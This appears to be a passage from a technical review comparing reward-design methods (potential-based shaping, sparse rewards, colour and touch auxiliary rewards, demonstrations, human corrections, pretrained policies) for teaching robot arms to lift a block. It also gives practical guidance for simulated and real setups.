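| Arm | Kinova Jaco, no touch sensors | Rethink Sawyer with a touch sensor |
| Action | 4 numbers: hand velocity and fingers | 5 numbers: the same plus wrist rotation |
| Auxiliary rewards | Open fingers, close fingers, bring the hand near the block | Move the colour in four directions, touch on, touch off |
| Task reward | Rises with the block's height up to 7.5 cm | 1 if touch is on and the gripper is 15 cm up, otherwise 0 |
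| Learning algorithm | Stochastic value gradients | Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation |
| Experience | About 1,200 episodes | About 9,000 episodes |

Episodes also took longer in 2020, averaging 58 seconds against 30 seconds in 2018 (total time, including resets, divided by the number of episodes). The 2020 arm therefore needed 7.5 times as many episodes but about 14 times as many hours.

The control scheme may explain much of the gap. Riedmiller and colleagues first tested their task in simulation with direct control of all nine joints and found that a real arm would have needed several days to learn it, so they switched to controlling the hand's velocity. To measure how much is lost by giving up object positions, someone would have to train one arm twice with the same controller, algorithm and task reward, changing only the auxiliary rewards.

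### Claims that nobody tested

Riedmiller and colleagues showed that their auxiliary rewards still worked when they replaced the cube with a banana-shaped object. They also write that a shaping reward would need careful retuning after this change. This is plausible, since the banana has a different height and fewer good grips, but they did not test it because they did not train with a shaping reward on either object.

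Hertweck and colleagues argue that sensor intentions need less prior knowledge than shaping. Their list of required equipment supports this, but they did not record how long a designer spent on either approach. They also did not train the real arm with a shaping reward, so nobody knows how much of the six days shaping would have saved.

Riedmiller and colleagues argue that shaping biases the arm towards the designer's solution, while a sparse reward lets it find a better one. Vasan and colleagues provide some support for this on reaching tasks. Neither DeepMind paper compares the quality of the final movements for lifting and stacking.

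### Demonstrations, corrections and pretrained policies

A designer may not need either approach if a person can show the robot what to do. Recorded demonstrations put successes into the replay buffer before training starts, so the Q update can use rewards from the first step. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) added demonstrations to a sparse reward and did much better than HER alone on the same three kinds of task. The original HER pick-and-place experiment had started half its training episodes with the box already in the gripper, and HER alone always failed without those starts.

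Kilinc and colleagues point out that demonstrations take human effort and often special equipment, that poor ones can produce a poor policy, and that some tasks, such as handling flexible objects with one robot hand, are hard for a person to demonstrate.

With *human corrections*, a person watches the robot train, takes control when it is about to fail, and steers it back. The corrections join the training data and cover exactly the situations the current policy handles badly. HIL-SERL, whose success classifier several later projects copied or cite, works this way. The method requires an operator during training, which is reasonable for a few hours but not for six days.

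Demonstrations can also replace the hand-written part of shaping. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) learns a potential from a few demonstrations and adds it to a 0-or-1 reward on real robots. *TaRL* (2026) learns its reward from the touch readings in demonstrations. These readings describe the contact and stay much the same wherever the object lies, so the reward does not depend on its position. The researchers tested TaRL on four simulated and two real tasks. Adding a reward learned from images improved the results further.

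People can also provide practice without a goal. In *PlayPolicy*, a person played with a cube through a robot hand for about 15 minutes. A policy that imitated this play then collected more data on its own, and a model trained on those data planned how to turn the cube to a requested angle. In simulation, this method turned the cube to within 0.6 radians (34 degrees) of the target in 91.4% of trials after 701,000 frames of data. PPO reached 86.7% after 344 million frames, about 490 times as many. At a stricter limit of 0.4 radians, PPO succeeded more often, in 86.7% of trials against 72.7%. The real hand achieved almost the same results as the simulated one, but a camera had to track tags on the cube.

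A third option is to improve a pretrained policy with a sparse reward. This needs neither shaping nor auxiliary objectives, as long as the policy sometimes succeeds.

It is unclear how common each method is in current manipulation research. *RARM* lists several responses to the difficulty of reward design (transfer from simulation, demonstrations with human interventions, rewards inferred from experts, hindsight relabelling and intrinsic motivation), but does not count the projects that use each one. Many of the 2026 projects use pretrained policies with a success label, often adding a learned progress score. Hand-written shaping remains common in simulation, including in work on grasping and robot hands. Sensor intentions in their 2020 form are much harder to find, although newer projects still use touch to guide exploration.

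### A simulator with exact object positions

If an engineer is training an arm in simulation to lift the block, with no demonstrations or pretrained policy, shaping is the best first choice. The simulator already provides every position, and the shaped policy learned fastest in the 2020 comparison.

The engineer should first let the untrained policy run for 20,000 steps and count the lifts. With ten or more, a sparse reward may be enough. A random arm will probably achieve none, so the next step is to write a potential for reaching and lifting, such as:

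$$\Phi = 0.25\,\bigl(1 - \tanh 5d\bigr) + 0.75\,\min\left(\frac{h}{0.15},\, 1\right)$$

Here d is the distance in metres from the pinch point to the block's centre, and h is the height in metres of the block's lowest point above the floor of the basket. With the gripper 20 cm away and the block on the floor, Φ is 0.06. It rises to 0.25 when the fingers surround the block, and to 1 when they have lifted it by 15 cm. Because h is measured from the block's lowest point, tilting the block on one edge does not increase the height term.

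The program adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task reward and sets the potential Φ to 0 at the end of each episode. These weights are only a starting point. If the arm reaches the block but never closes its fingers, the engineer can start some episodes with the block already in the gripper, as Popov and colleagues did. If training takes little compute, a language model can search for better reward code.

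Before relying on the result, the engineer should train several policies with the shaping reward and several without it. The runs without it show whether the shaping was necessary and, if any succeed, whether it slowed the final movement. If the policy will later run on a real arm, training should also include errors in the block's position. Andrychowicz and colleagues transferred their pick-and-place policy to a real robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with random position errors of about 1 cm, it succeeded in all five.

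Auxiliary policies make more sense in simulation when the engineer cannot tell which stages the task requires, or wants one set of rewards for many tasks with the same objects. The stacking and tidying experiments of Riedmiller and colleagues are examples.

### One real arm, two cameras and no tracking

Now suppose the engineer has a single real arm, two fixed cameras, a touch sensor in the gripper and no system for locating the block. The engineer can keep the success test from the 2020 experiment, since it needs only the touch sensor and the joint angles.

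A pretrained policy is the quickest option to test. At 20 steps per second, 20,000 steps take about 17 minutes of motion. At 150 steps per attempt, that is about 133 attempts, so ten successes correspond to a success rate of 7.5%. If the policy reaches that rate, the engineer can fine-tune it with the sparse reward and leave out the extra signals. If it doesn't, and someone can steer the arm by remote control, the engineer can try demonstrations next.

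If neither is available, colour and touch intentions are the best-supported option because a real arm with nearly the same equipment has already learned to lift a block using them. The engineer would use the same six auxiliary rewards, a separate policy for each, and a learned scheduler, and could expect training to take about a week. The block needs a colour that is rare in the background. Generic curiosity is a weaker choice because a moving arm fills much of the image, and touch-weighted curiosity needs force maps that this gripper does not provide.

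With this equipment, a distance reward could use two calibrated cameras and the same colour filter to estimate the block's position. This would be worthwhile if building and maintaining the estimate and training with it took less than the week that the sensor intentions need. The engineer would have to guess the training time, since Hertweck and colleagues did not try shaping on their real arm.

With the colour rewards, the engineer should check on the first day of training how far the block moves. The arm may only be covering coloured pixels, and finding this early avoids wasting the rest of the week.
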